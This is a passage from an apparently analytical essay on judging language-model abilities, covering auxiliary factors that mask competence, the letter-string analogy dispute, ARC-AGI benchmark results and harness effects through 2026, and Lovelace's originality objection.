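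Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, define competence as the computational capacity to meet a task's standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't require deciding whether a language model "knows" anything. They complain that researchers mostly apply the distinction between competence and performance in one direction. Researchers look for a shortcut that could explain a model's success, but often accept its failure as evidence that it lacks the ability.

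The classic case of performance without competence is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with its hoof. Mitchell cites the horse as a warning in her Quanta Magazine interview. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst suspected that Hans was picking up cues from the questioner, so he had people ask questions whose answers they did not know, and Hans began to fail. Researchers can investigate a failure the way Pfungst investigated Hans's success, by naming a possible cause, removing it and seeing what changes.

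### What can hide an ability

An auxiliary factor is anything that makes a system fail a test even though it has the tested ability. Millière and Rathkopf distinguish three kinds in language models: the demands of the task, limits on computation when answering, and interference between mechanisms.

A test may require abilities other than the one it is meant to measure. Babies of six to nine months look towards an object when someone names it, long before they can say the word, so a test that required speech would miss what they understand. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 openly available models, pretrained only, with between 1 and 70 billion weights. To test grammar, they used pairs such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In one condition, they asked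 the model which sentence was more grammatical. In the other, they only checked which sentence it gave the higher probability.

The models generally did better when Hu and Frank compared the probabilities than when they asked the models directly. In two of the five model families, asking produced results hardly better than chance, so a researcher who only asked would have concluded that those models could not tell good grammar from bad. The gap between the methods mostly shrank as models got larger. These models are now outdated, and a current model trained to follow instructions would have little trouble with such a question, but a new kind of test may still make unfamiliar demands on it.

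A model can fail at a problem that it would solve with more computation. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues in 2025, that can repeat part of its internal computation any number of times before it produces a word. One test sentence was about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and had to get larger jars because the *blank* were too big. After a few repetitions the model gave "jars" a higher probability than "glow sticks", but after more repetitions it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. The weights and the question had stayed the same, so the first answer did not show that the model was unable to solve the problem. GPT-6 Astra's game scores rose when a harness preserved its reasoning, which may be a similar case.

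Interference can hide an ability during a test. A bilingual child, for example, may do badly on a vocabulary test because words from the other language get in the way. Neel Nanda and colleagues found something similar in small transformers trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock, so 9 plus 5 makes 2. The network first memorises the sums in its training data and later forms a general method of adding. For a while it contains both, and the memorised answers worsen its performance on new sums until further training removes them.

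Millière and Rathkopf say the network had a hidden competence during that period. This is their most debatable example, because a general method that rarely determines the answer is of little use, and a tester can only discover it by looking inside the network. Whether the network counts as competent depends on whether "ideal conditions" may include removing part of the system.

### Nested sentences

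An unequal comparison with people once made transformers look much worse at grammar than they were. Many linguists regard nesting, putting one clause inside another, as a hallmark of human language. In "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the verb "holds" must agree with "man", although the plural "cabinets" comes right before it. *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues, 2021) tested four versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, by giving them the beginnings of such sentences and checking whether they assigned a higher probability to the correct form of the verb than to the wrong one. The models almost always got the inner verb right when the three words "near the cabinets" were left out, but when those words were included, they were wrong more than half the time on this pattern of singulars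 and plurals, which is worse than guessing.

*Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020), an earlier study of an older type of network, found that people stayed above chance on sentences of this kind. But they had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had to complete the sentences without preparation. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) recounts how Andrew Lampinen repeated the test in 2023 with Chinchilla, a larger transformer, and put several example sentences before each test sentence. Chinchilla then did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Size alone does not explain this, because the still larger GPT-3 had failed on the hardest sentences when given no examples. Lampinen also reanalysed the human data and found that even after training, people were close to chance the first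 few times they met the difficult constructions.

The examples may have taught Chinchilla the construction rather than revealed an ability it already had. If so, its original failure was real evidence that the ability was missing. The comparison with people is fair either way, since they had training too.

In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied what examples do in a much simpler task. Each example consists of three arbitrary words, and the third repeats either the first or the second. Gemma 2-2B, a small open model, correctly repeated the first word 17% of the time after one example and 99% of the time after ten. Wessel recorded the activity of certain components while the model processed ten examples, then copied it into a run with only one, which raised accuracy to 88%. Copying the activity into a run with no examples raised accuracy from 1%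 to 56%, while copying from random components had no such effect.

The 1% is not really a failure, because without an example nothing in the prompt indicates which word to repeat. The copied activity could also have contained the answer itself, so Wessel tried copying only the components that retrieve the final word, and accuracy in the run without examples reached just 18%. In another model, Llama 3.1-8B, activity that represented the rule worked about equally well when it came from examples with entirely different words. So for this rule, the examples seem mostly to activate mechanisms that were already in the weights. Wessel leaves open whether the same is true of richer kinds of reasoning, so the suspicion about Chinchilla could still be right.

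### The letter-string dispute

If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people say that i j k l becomes i j k m. In 2023 the psychologists Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu gave analogies of this kind to GPT-3 and to 57 students, and GPT-3 beat the average student on most types. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), asked whether GPT-3 was finding analogies or reciting its training data, in which the ordinary alphabet is everywhere. They wrote new puzzles with a scrambled alphabet:

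x y l k w b f z t n, followed by j r q a h v g m u o, and finally p d i c s e

Suppose that in this alphabet q a h v becomes q a h m. What does k w b f become? Only the last letter has changed, from v to m. The letters after v in this alphabet are g and m, so the last letter has moved forward two places, even though m comes before v in the ordinary alphabet. The letters after f are z and t, so the answer is k w b t.

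Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger comparison with 28 scrambled alphabets and several others made of symbols. On the simplest puzzles, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models did much worse with the altered ones, especially those made of symbols. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' analogy-making was often less robust than people's.

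Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, blamed an auxiliary factor for the failures. They argued that a solver has to convert the letters into positions in the scrambled alphabet, and that language models were known to count badly. To test this, they let GPT-4 write and run its own programs to look up the positions. It then did about as well as people, with 50 mistakes in 120 puzzles, and significantly better than it had done without programs. In one type of puzzle, GPT-4 used a program to measure the size of the step in only one case out of ten. It got that case right and the other nine wrong.

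This experiment is flawed because it changed two things at once. In the condition without programs, GPT-4 was instructed to give only the answer. In the other condition it could write at length, and it usually reasoned step by step, so the improvement may have come partly from the chain of thought. A further condition, with reasoning but no programs, would have separated the two effects.

Lewis and Mitchell had another reason to doubt the explanation. A solver can find the letter after b without knowing that b is the sixth letter, and GPT-4 was always right when they asked it for the next letter in their altered alphabets. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a solver must still keep track of how many steps to take, which is easier for people because they can look back at the alphabet. This is plausible for the puzzle above, which has two steps, but Lewis and Mitchell's simplest puzzles never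 require a step of more than one place. GPT-4 apparently had the parts of the solution but could not combine them without writing out its working. That would fit a limit on computation better than a difficulty with counting, but Lewis and Mitchell left the study of chains of thought to later research.

Researchers still cite both sides, for example in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy* (2026). But the results only concern models from 2022 to early 2024, before reasoning models, which routinely write a chain of thought.

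### Successes by unfamiliar methods

Critics make the opposite mistake when they dismiss a success because the model achieved it differently from a person. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic chauvinism. They argue that a network that uses a general method no school teaches can still add, because the method works for sums the network has not encountered before. A stored table of sums, like Block's stored conversations, could answer only the sums it contains.

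Millière and Rathkopf accept that research has to begin with human abilities, because we know those best, but they object to turning the details of those abilities into requirements. If the definition of addition mentioned neurons, no computer could add, and no experiment could change that. Researchers can also be wrong about which mechanisms a task requires. Some had suggested that certain visual reasoning tasks require feedback, in which later stages of processing send signals back to earlier ones. Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, examined such tasks and found that feedback might not be necessary.

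A difference in method still matters when it predicts failure elsewhere. Lewis and Mitchell also used 18 puzzles in which the solver decides which of two stories has the same causal structure as a third. They noticed that the correct story often matched the third story sentence by sentence, so a solver could succeed by comparing sentences and ignoring causes. They rewrote the correct stories to remove this match, expecting GPT-4 to do worse if it had been relying on it. GPT-4's score fell from 86% to 72%, and people's fell from 78% to 70%. Both may have relied partly on the shortcut, and 18 puzzles are too few to show that GPT-4 relied on it more.

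The same standard applies to GPT-4's use of programs on the letter puzzles. Lewis and Mitchell object that arithmetic violates the spirit of these puzzles, which Douglas Hofstadter designed to study analogy. That alone doesn't show that the method fails. They add that the programs helped less with puzzles about sorting or repairing a sequence. GPT-4 got all 20 repair puzzles wrong. This second objection is better because it shows where the method fails.

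However, 16 of those 20 answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. In one sorting puzzle, which uses the scrambled alphabet, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The rule could be to put the letters in order or to swap the second and fourth letters. For h r q a j, the first rule gives j r q a h, which the graders counted as correct, and the second gives h a q r j, which they counted as wrong. Answers that followed an alternative rule made up 46% of GPT-4's mistakes, and 39% of people's mistakes in Lewis and Mitchell's data. Webb and colleagues also report that GPT-4's results across the types of puzzle mostly resembled those of people. The weak spots are therefore poor evidence that the programs caused GPT-4 to make mistakes.

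### When an excuse counts

The claim that a language model has an ability helps us predict what it will do only if some failures would count against the claim. A determined defender could blame any failure on an auxiliary factor. If the wording was clear, perhaps the model needed more computation, and if it had plenty, perhaps some other mechanism interfered.

A rule can prevent this. Anyone who excuses a failure must name a factor and predict that the model will succeed without it, and someone must then test that prediction by removing the factor. An untested excuse may still slightly lower the weight of a failure if there is independent evidence that the factor affects similar models, but it does not turn the failure into evidence of competence.

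Some alternative explanations for a failure can be tested and ruled out. Lewis and Mitchell used grids of digits in which the solver works out the pattern and fills a gap. GPT-4 got 81% right when the gap was in the bottom right-hand corner, as in the original puzzles, but only 48% when it could be anywhere. People scored 72% and 77% respectively. Trouble finding the gap does not explain GPT-4's drop, because it located the gap correctly in all nine positions when Lewis and Mitchell asked it to. It may partly explain the similar drop in GPT-3.5, which found the gap in only six positions. Difficulty with counting does not explain the drops either, since these puzzles have no scrambled alphabet to count through.

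Another possible excuse for GPT-4's failure is that pretraining prepares a model to continue text, and the answer is a continuation of the text only when the gap comes last. If this is right, GPT-4 should recover when it can first copy out the grid with the gap at the end. The excuse is respectable because this prediction could be false, but we shouldn't accept it until someone has tested it.

In one case, Hu and Frank found that an easier test format did not help much. A chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. Many people first think that the coat costs $3, but the correct answer is $1.50. Hu and Frank did not require the models to produce an answer, and only compared the probabilities of the correct answer and the tempting one. The larger models still assigned a much higher probability to the tempting answer, so evidently their difficulty was not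 just in putting the answer into words.

Researchers who remove a factor that might explain a failure must take care not to supply the missing ability as well. Nearly anyone can multiply six-digit numbers with a calculator, but this doesn't show that they can do it in their heads. Webb and colleagues' experiment is reasonably safe from this objection, because GPT-4 wrote the programs itself, without being told to, and used them only to find positions. It still had to work out which rule connected the strings. The objection would succeed if the experiment were testing the ability to count.

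Even a well-tested excuse for a failure bears only on whether the model has the ability. A person who uses the model under the conditions in which it failed still gets the wrong answer.

### Are the human scores sound?

Comparing a model with people is only reliable if researchers have measured the people properly. Lewis and Mitchell's participants, recruited online, did better on the simplest of the original letter puzzles than Webb and colleagues' students. Lewis and Mitchell suggest that the procedure or the choice of participants may explain the difference. A claim that GPT-3 beats the average person at these puzzles therefore depends partly on which people took the test and how.

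People and models should also get equivalent help. Lewis and Mitchell's participants saw a worked example before they started, so the comparison may have been unfair, as with the nested sentences. But Lewis and Mitchell had also tried giving the models the human instructions with a worked example, and the models scored better with a shorter prompt that had none, so at least a single example did not bring them up to the human level.

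Other differences are harder to remove. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (2022), Cowley and colleagues point out that people get worse at a task as they tire, while an algorithm can repeat it without tiring. People also cannot set aside what they know about the world, so what looks like the same task may be a different one for them.

In some tests, the official answers are doubtful. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, took 30 questions from each of nine well-known benchmarks on subjects such as irony, morality and social situations, and gave them to 117 people. On average, people's responses matched the official answer 69.7% of the time. In a test of whether remarks are supportive, the figure was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark counts the remark "There's nothing wrong with the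 quotations or discussing her art" as unsupportive, but people gave it an average rating of 69 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 100 meant definitely supportive.

To score 100% on such a benchmark, a model would have to give the designers' answer to some questions that most people would answer differently, so a lower score could reflect better judgement. Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjects on which opinions differ, and their criticism does not extend to fields such as mathematics, where an answer can be right whatever most people think. Their results therefore cast doubt on claims about models' social understanding much more than on claims about their ability to write proofs.

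They also recommend comparing the whole spread of answers, including errors and uncertainty, to find out whether a model is human-like. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) describes such a comparison for the digit grids, in which researchers would look at how accuracy, response times and types of error change as the puzzles get harder. Accuracy is enough to judge whether a model is human-level, provided that the people had a fair test and the answers are right.

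Researchers have to judge human mistakes by the same standard as a model's. The philosopher Cameron Buckner coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of judging other creatures against an exaggerated picture of human ability. Millière sees a risk of this when researchers expect near-perfect scores from a language model but blame people's errors on inattention. On the hardest of Lewis and Mitchell's letter puzzles, people got 26% right and GPT-4 got 20%. If GPT-4's failures on those puzzles showed that it had no capacity for analogy, then by the same reasoning most of the human participants had none either.

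## Can language models solve tasks unlike those they were trained on?

A system can do well at a task because it has practised that task or because it has a general ability to learn, and testing it on familiar material doesn't show which. The programs that beat the best human players at Go had trained on the game at enormous scale and could do nothing else. New tasks help separate the two explanations because the system hasn't practised them. They are the natural test under Chollet's definition, and they also matter to people who define general intelligence by breadth, since a system that fails whenever a task is new has only the skills it has practised, however many those are.

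Newness is a matter of degree. No learner could solve a task that had nothing in common with anything it had met before, so the ARC tests assume a small stock of knowledge that people have from early childhood. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) lists the main items: objects persist, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be counted, and shapes can be symmetrical or connected. The tasks need no language and no facts about the world. Each one combines these ideas in a way the solver should not have seen before.

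### Puzzles with coloured grids

Chollet published the first version, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle consists of a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives several examples of such rules, one of which is to remove everything except the largest object. Here is a small invented puzzle with that rule, in which digits stand for colours and dots for empty cells:

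```
Pair 1                 Pair 2                 New grid
2 2 . .    2 2 . .     2 . . 6    . . . 6     . . 5 5
2 . . 7    2 . . .     . . . 6    . . . 6     8 . 5 5
. . . 7    . . . .     9 9 . 6    . . . 6     8 . . .
4 . . .    . . . .     . . . .    . . . .     8 . . 1
```

The largest object survives in both pairs, so the answer keeps the four 5s and removes the rest. The first pair would also fit a rule of keeping everything with the colour 2, or keeping whatever is in the top left-hand corner, but in the second pair the 2 in the corner disappears. The second pair also rules out keeping the widest object, which would be the 9s. Memorising this answer would not help with the next puzzle, which has a different rule.

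People find these puzzles easy. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), two people who tried the private set scored 97% and 98%. Computers did badly for years. In 2020, the winner of a competition among 913 teams solved about 20% with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models became much larger over the next few years, but pretraining alone hardly improved their scores.

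Progress came in 2024 from systems that do more computation when given a new puzzle. One method, test-time training, adjusts a network's weights using the puzzle's examples before the network answers. A competition team scored 53.5% with this method. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, also did far better than earlier language models. ARC Prize (2025) considers this the moment when AI went beyond pure memorisation.

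ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It uses the same kind of grids as the first version, but the rules involve several steps or depend on what a symbol means in the puzzle. The average puzzle takes people about five minutes, compared with 30 seconds for the first version, and at least two untrained people solved each puzzle. Language models again scored low at first. The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* reports 9.9% for GPT-5 and about 16% for Grok 4, although both solved about two thirds of the first version. By December 2025, ARC Prize had measured 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 89.2% for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, about fifteen months after the release, and 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November. Models had taken about five years to do well on the first version.

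A high score on these puzzles does not require general intelligence. Researchers at Cognizant trained a network with only 75 million weights on ARC puzzles alone. Training and testing together took about four hours on a single chip. The network solved about 76% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, more than GPT-5, although it cannot hold a conversation or do anything else that GPT-5 can. It scored only 17% on ARC-AGI-2, so that version was harder to prepare for, at least by this method.

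ARC Prize suspects that the big companies' models also had a good deal of practice, whether intentionally or not. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the third version, explains how this could happen. A developer asks a model to invent puzzles and solve them, uses a program to check the answers, trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones, and repeats the process. After millions of puzzles, the model will have seen rules similar to most of those a designer is likely to think of, so even puzzles that have been kept secret can contain little that is new to it.

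The paper's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC Prize gave the model grids of plain numbers, without mentioning ARC or colours, and in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were in the training data, but weaker evidence that practice explains the model's score, because the model could have learned the colours from a few web pages about the format.

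### Games without instructions

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the third version of ARC-AGI on 25 March. It consists of 135 small games with no instructions and no stated rules or goals. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours, and can press a few keys or click on a cell. The game waits for each action, so quick reactions don't help. In a game called cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. Nobody tells the player that this is the goal, or which key turns the container.

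The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". They also checked that the games differed from one another. If a single program that solved two games was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar. Each game has several levels, starting with an easy one that shows the player how the game works. Later levels combine what the player has learnt. ARC Prize published 25 of the games, uses 55 to test the companies' models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work in different ways.

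To calibrate the games, ARC Prize paid nearly 500 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, once each, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished it, which is the basis for its claim that humans can solve 100% of the games. But the per-game results in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* add up to a much lower success rate for individuals. Across the public games, players finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the easiest game, but only two of twelve finished one of the hardest.

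The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for the level is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions and the model takes 40, it scores (20/40)², or 25%. Squaring the ratio penalises wasted actions heavily, so a model that tries everything at random scores very little even if it eventually wins. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, when finishing the level would score only 4%. An unfinished level scores zero.

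Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the levels have weights of 1 to 5, which add up to 15. A model that scores 100%, 25% and 25% on the first three levels and then gets stuck has a game score of (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.25)/15, or 15%. The game score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 6/15, or 40%. This stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by playing the early ones very fast. The final score is the average over all games.

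The second-best human player originally set the baseline for each level. In April, ARC Prize changed the baseline to the median of the players who completed the level. In at least one game, players had to make an early choice blindly, and the wrong choice could rule out the shortest route, so a lucky player could set a baseline that nobody could match by reasoning. ARC Prize also began to give some credit for beating the baseline. The paper's text limits the score for a level to 115%, but the formula would allow 132% because it squares the ratio after capping it. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. The new baseline is still demanding because the median excludes people who got stuck before completing the level.

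### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest of the four leading models, with 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that completed only the first level of every five-level game, as efficiently as the baseline, would have scored 6.7%. These models evidently failed most of the introductory levels or needed several times as many actions as a person.

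Two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, did no better, scoring 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recordings of their play on the public games to find out why. AI agents compared each model's reasoning with the correct strategy, and people checked the findings. The most common problem was that a model noticed what an action did but failed to work out from it how the game worked. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had discovered by its fourth action that one key turned the container and by its sixth that another dipped it in paint, but it never combined the two actions to copy the pattern.

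The models also mistook new games for old ones. GPT-5.5 played one game as if it were Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against bricks, when it was about combinations of keys. A model could also complete a level without understanding it. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of another game in 37 actions while acting on the false theory that a click teleported its character, an error that happened not to matter on that level. The second level required pushing things into matching outlines, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking and never recovered. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently, while GPT-5.5 sometimes described the right theory but kept switching to others.

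In these recordings, the models often described correctly what had changed on the screen, so it is hard to blame their failures on poor visual perception. The recordings do not rule out another auxiliary factor, the loss of a model's hidden reasoning after every action, which became important over the summer.

The table shows how the scores rose from there. The standard harness discards the hidden reasoning, and the provider harness preserves it.

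| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
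| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

In the provider harness, GPT-6 Astra beat the median person on nearly every level and used about half as many actions on average. This result, from ARC Prize's own data, refuted its expectation that people would remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games. Astra wrote itself notes in a shorthand it had invented, recording where each object was, how the objects affected one another and which actions to take in which order. In doing so, it went from observations to a theory, which GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had failed to do four months earlier.

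The claim that Astra learns these games "as efficiently as a human" is true only if efficiency is measured in actions. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted. The price of computing may well fall, though, and the number of actions is the better measure of how much experience a player needs within a game.

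### Is it the model or the harness?

The software around Astra, called a harness, explains only part of its 99.9% score, though Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, gives it the credit. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that preserved reasoning and condensed histories raised the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 7.8% to 38.3%. OpenAI ran that test itself, so the comparison with ARC Prize's figures is rough, but GPT-5.6 Sol with these features still scored well below Astra without them. Moving from the standard harness to a more generous one added about 30 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 for Astra. Changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra added about 55 points in the standard harness and 62 in the more generous one.

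A harness can also supply an ability the model lacks. Before the launch, ARC Prize found an example in a harness that researchers at Duke University had built after studying three of the public games. With this harness, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a different game it scored 0% with or without the harness. The harness seems to have contained a strategy that suited only some games.

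The provider harness, by contrast, contains nothing about the games. OpenAI developed its features for all its customers. With them, Astra used 49% fewer tokens on the games it solved in both harnesses, so the extra points did not come from more computation. Astra apparently no longer had to work out the same things again after every move. This fits the idea that the standard harness hides an ability Astra has.

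The results at different reasoning settings support the same conclusion. In the provider harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off. In the standard harness, it scored 35.2% without reasoning, about twice its score at the low reasoning setting. One possible explanation for this odd result is that a model without hidden reasoning has to think in its visible reply, which the standard harness preserves.

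In April, ARC Prize said that it would use no harness for official scores. After OpenAI's test in July, Chollet still ruled out software made for the benchmark, but accepted general settings that any customer can use, as long as ARC Prize reports them along with their cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

Scores from the provider harness show that a system available today can learn unfamiliar games faster than people. Scores from the standard harness are the relevant evidence on whether the network can decide for itself what is worth writing down. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a best score of 81.2% in the standard harness, by Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra comes first in the provider harness, so which model is better at these games depends on the harness used.

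### Training for the test

The format of ARC-AGI-3 has been public since its launch, and a preview was available in summer 2025. A company could therefore train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the private ones. Games suit reinforcement learning particularly well because a program can check whether the player has won.

Claude Opus 5 raised this suspicion in July, when it scored almost four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* compares this with its result on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, a statistical tie with Fable 5 and Kimi K3, and its improvement over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one game with common mechanics before making its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in a game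 that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on games of the same kind, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. ARC Prize attributed the gain to better logical reasoning, and both explanations could be partly right.

OpenAI could also have trained Astra on similar games. If it did, comparing how many actions Astra and people took leaves out a lot of Astra's earlier practice. The human players had probably played video games before too, though not thousands of games like these. Either way, Astra still had to discover how each private game worked, and did so quickly. But if it had trained on similar games, its success would show an ability to learn new games rather than new tasks in general.

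In ARC Prize's competition, entries must run offline, and developers may design them for the test. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56% on private games. ARC Prize (2026) describes the team's leading entry in June as a small open language model that plays by writing and running programs. A system built for these games around a modest model can do rather well, so a good score is much stronger evidence of general ability when it comes from a model that nobody prepared for the test.

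Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are not conclusive either, because success on them does not reliably carry over to the ARC-AGI-3 games. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games in November. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from October scored 78.1% on the puzzles and 5.81% on the games. Astra's success on the games might likewise not carry over to later kinds of tasks. The best safeguard against being misled is evidence from work that has little to do with games, such as new mathematical proofs.

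### A test that does not start from people

In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London raises another objection to the ARC tests, that they test whether a machine behaves as a human would, which is not necessarily intelligent behaviour. Zenil's team published an alternative in *Nature Communications* that tests abstraction and prediction using the mathematics of randomness.

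A sequence can be said to have a pattern if a program shorter than the sequence can generate it. The numbers 2, 3, 5, 8, 12 and 17 have a pattern, since the steps between them are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. A system that finds this rule can predict that 23 comes next, while a system that has only stored the six numbers cannot. A random sequence has no such program, and nobody can predict how it continues. Zenil regards this kind of compression as the core of science, in which a few laws replace a long list of observations.

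Zenil's criticism of ARC is too strong. ARC Prize chooses tasks that people can do, but it doesn't reward a model for playing like a person, and Astra gets full marks for playing in half as many moves as a person. The criticism is stronger against the grid puzzles because, as with the letter puzzles, more than one rule can fit the examples, and the official answer follows the rule that people find natural. Zenil's approach uses the shortest rule instead, but this isn't fully neutral either. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and with very short sequences that choice can decide which rule is shortest.

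Surprisingly, newer versions of the language models did worse than their predecessors. Zenil took this as a sign that developers optimise their models for human-centred tests, so that the models appear more intelligent than they are. That is possible, and the pattern would resemble Opus 5's uneven results on Witness. But the scores could also have fallen for more ordinary reasons, such as a change in how the newer models format their answers. The study predates GPT-6 Astra, so it cannot show whether the trend continued.

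Zenil's test is also a poor guide to whether a model has the kind of general intelligence people have, because it measures models against a flawless system. Zenil calls such a system superintelligent, and no human meets that definition. A model could fall far short of the ideal and still be better than any person at finding patterns. Zenil was surprised by the progress of pure language models, and now thinks the researchers who bet on pattern matching and more data were more right than they had seemed.

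### Has the standard moved?

People who think language models have general intelligence often complain that when a machine passes a test that was supposed to be decisive, critics announce a harder one. ARC Prize's statements in 2026 are open to this complaint. In April, when models scored below 1%, it presented its human data as proof that AGI had not arrived. In September, when Astra scored 99.9%, it declined to call Astra an AGI, arguing that the games are far more closed and rule-bound than the wider world.

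The record mostly supports ARC Prize. In its April paper, before any model had reached 1%, it described the gap between AI and human intelligence as a moving target that would require new versions of the test. TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), published on launch day, mentions plans for annual versions up to a fifth. The two main scoring changes ARC Prize made after the launch, the median baseline and the provider harness, both helped the models.

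An ability can be necessary for general intelligence without being sufficient, so it is also consistent to treat failure as proof that a model lacks general intelligence without treating success as proof that it has it. But if failure on the games makes general intelligence less likely, success must make it more likely. Anyone who was confident in April that models lacked general intelligence because of their low scores should have become less confident by September. ARC Prize accepted this to some extent when it called Astra meaningful progress towards generalisation.

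Its caution about the wider world has some support. The research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The two models in the title had scored 97.7% and 100% on the games. Many of the people who played the games in San Francisco would presumably not have met Epoch's standard either, so the result is evidence that the games don't measure everything, but much weaker evidence that the models lack general intelligence.

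The complaint would be fair if no result could ever satisfy ARC Prize, but one could. The foundation defines AGI as human efficiency in learning any human skill. Although the gap between people and machines is a moving target by definition, this standard stays the same however many new tests are released. Machines would meet it if designers could no longer find anything that people learn more easily. The first three versions of the test all applied this standard, since untrained people had to be able to solve every task.

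ARC-AGI-4 may set a different standard from earlier versions. Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch it in early 2027 and wants it to measure invention, meaning tasks that call for new ideas. The standard will stay the same if ordinary people can do these tasks in an afternoon. But if the tasks require the originality of a good scientist, most people would fail them too, and a model's failure would not show that it lacks the general intelligence of an ordinary person.

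## Do new proofs and research results show general intelligence?

When a model answers an exam question, the answer may have been in its training data. That rarely explains a proof of something nobody had proved before. New proofs also help test an old objection to thinking machines, that they can only rearrange what people have given them.

### The originality objection

Ada Lovelace made the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never completed. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Alan Turing answered her in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He doubted that people could meet her standard, since nobody can be certain that their original work did not grow from something they were taught. He also rejected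 the weaker claim that a machine can never surprise us, saying that machines often surprised him, usually because he had not worked out carefully enough what they would do.

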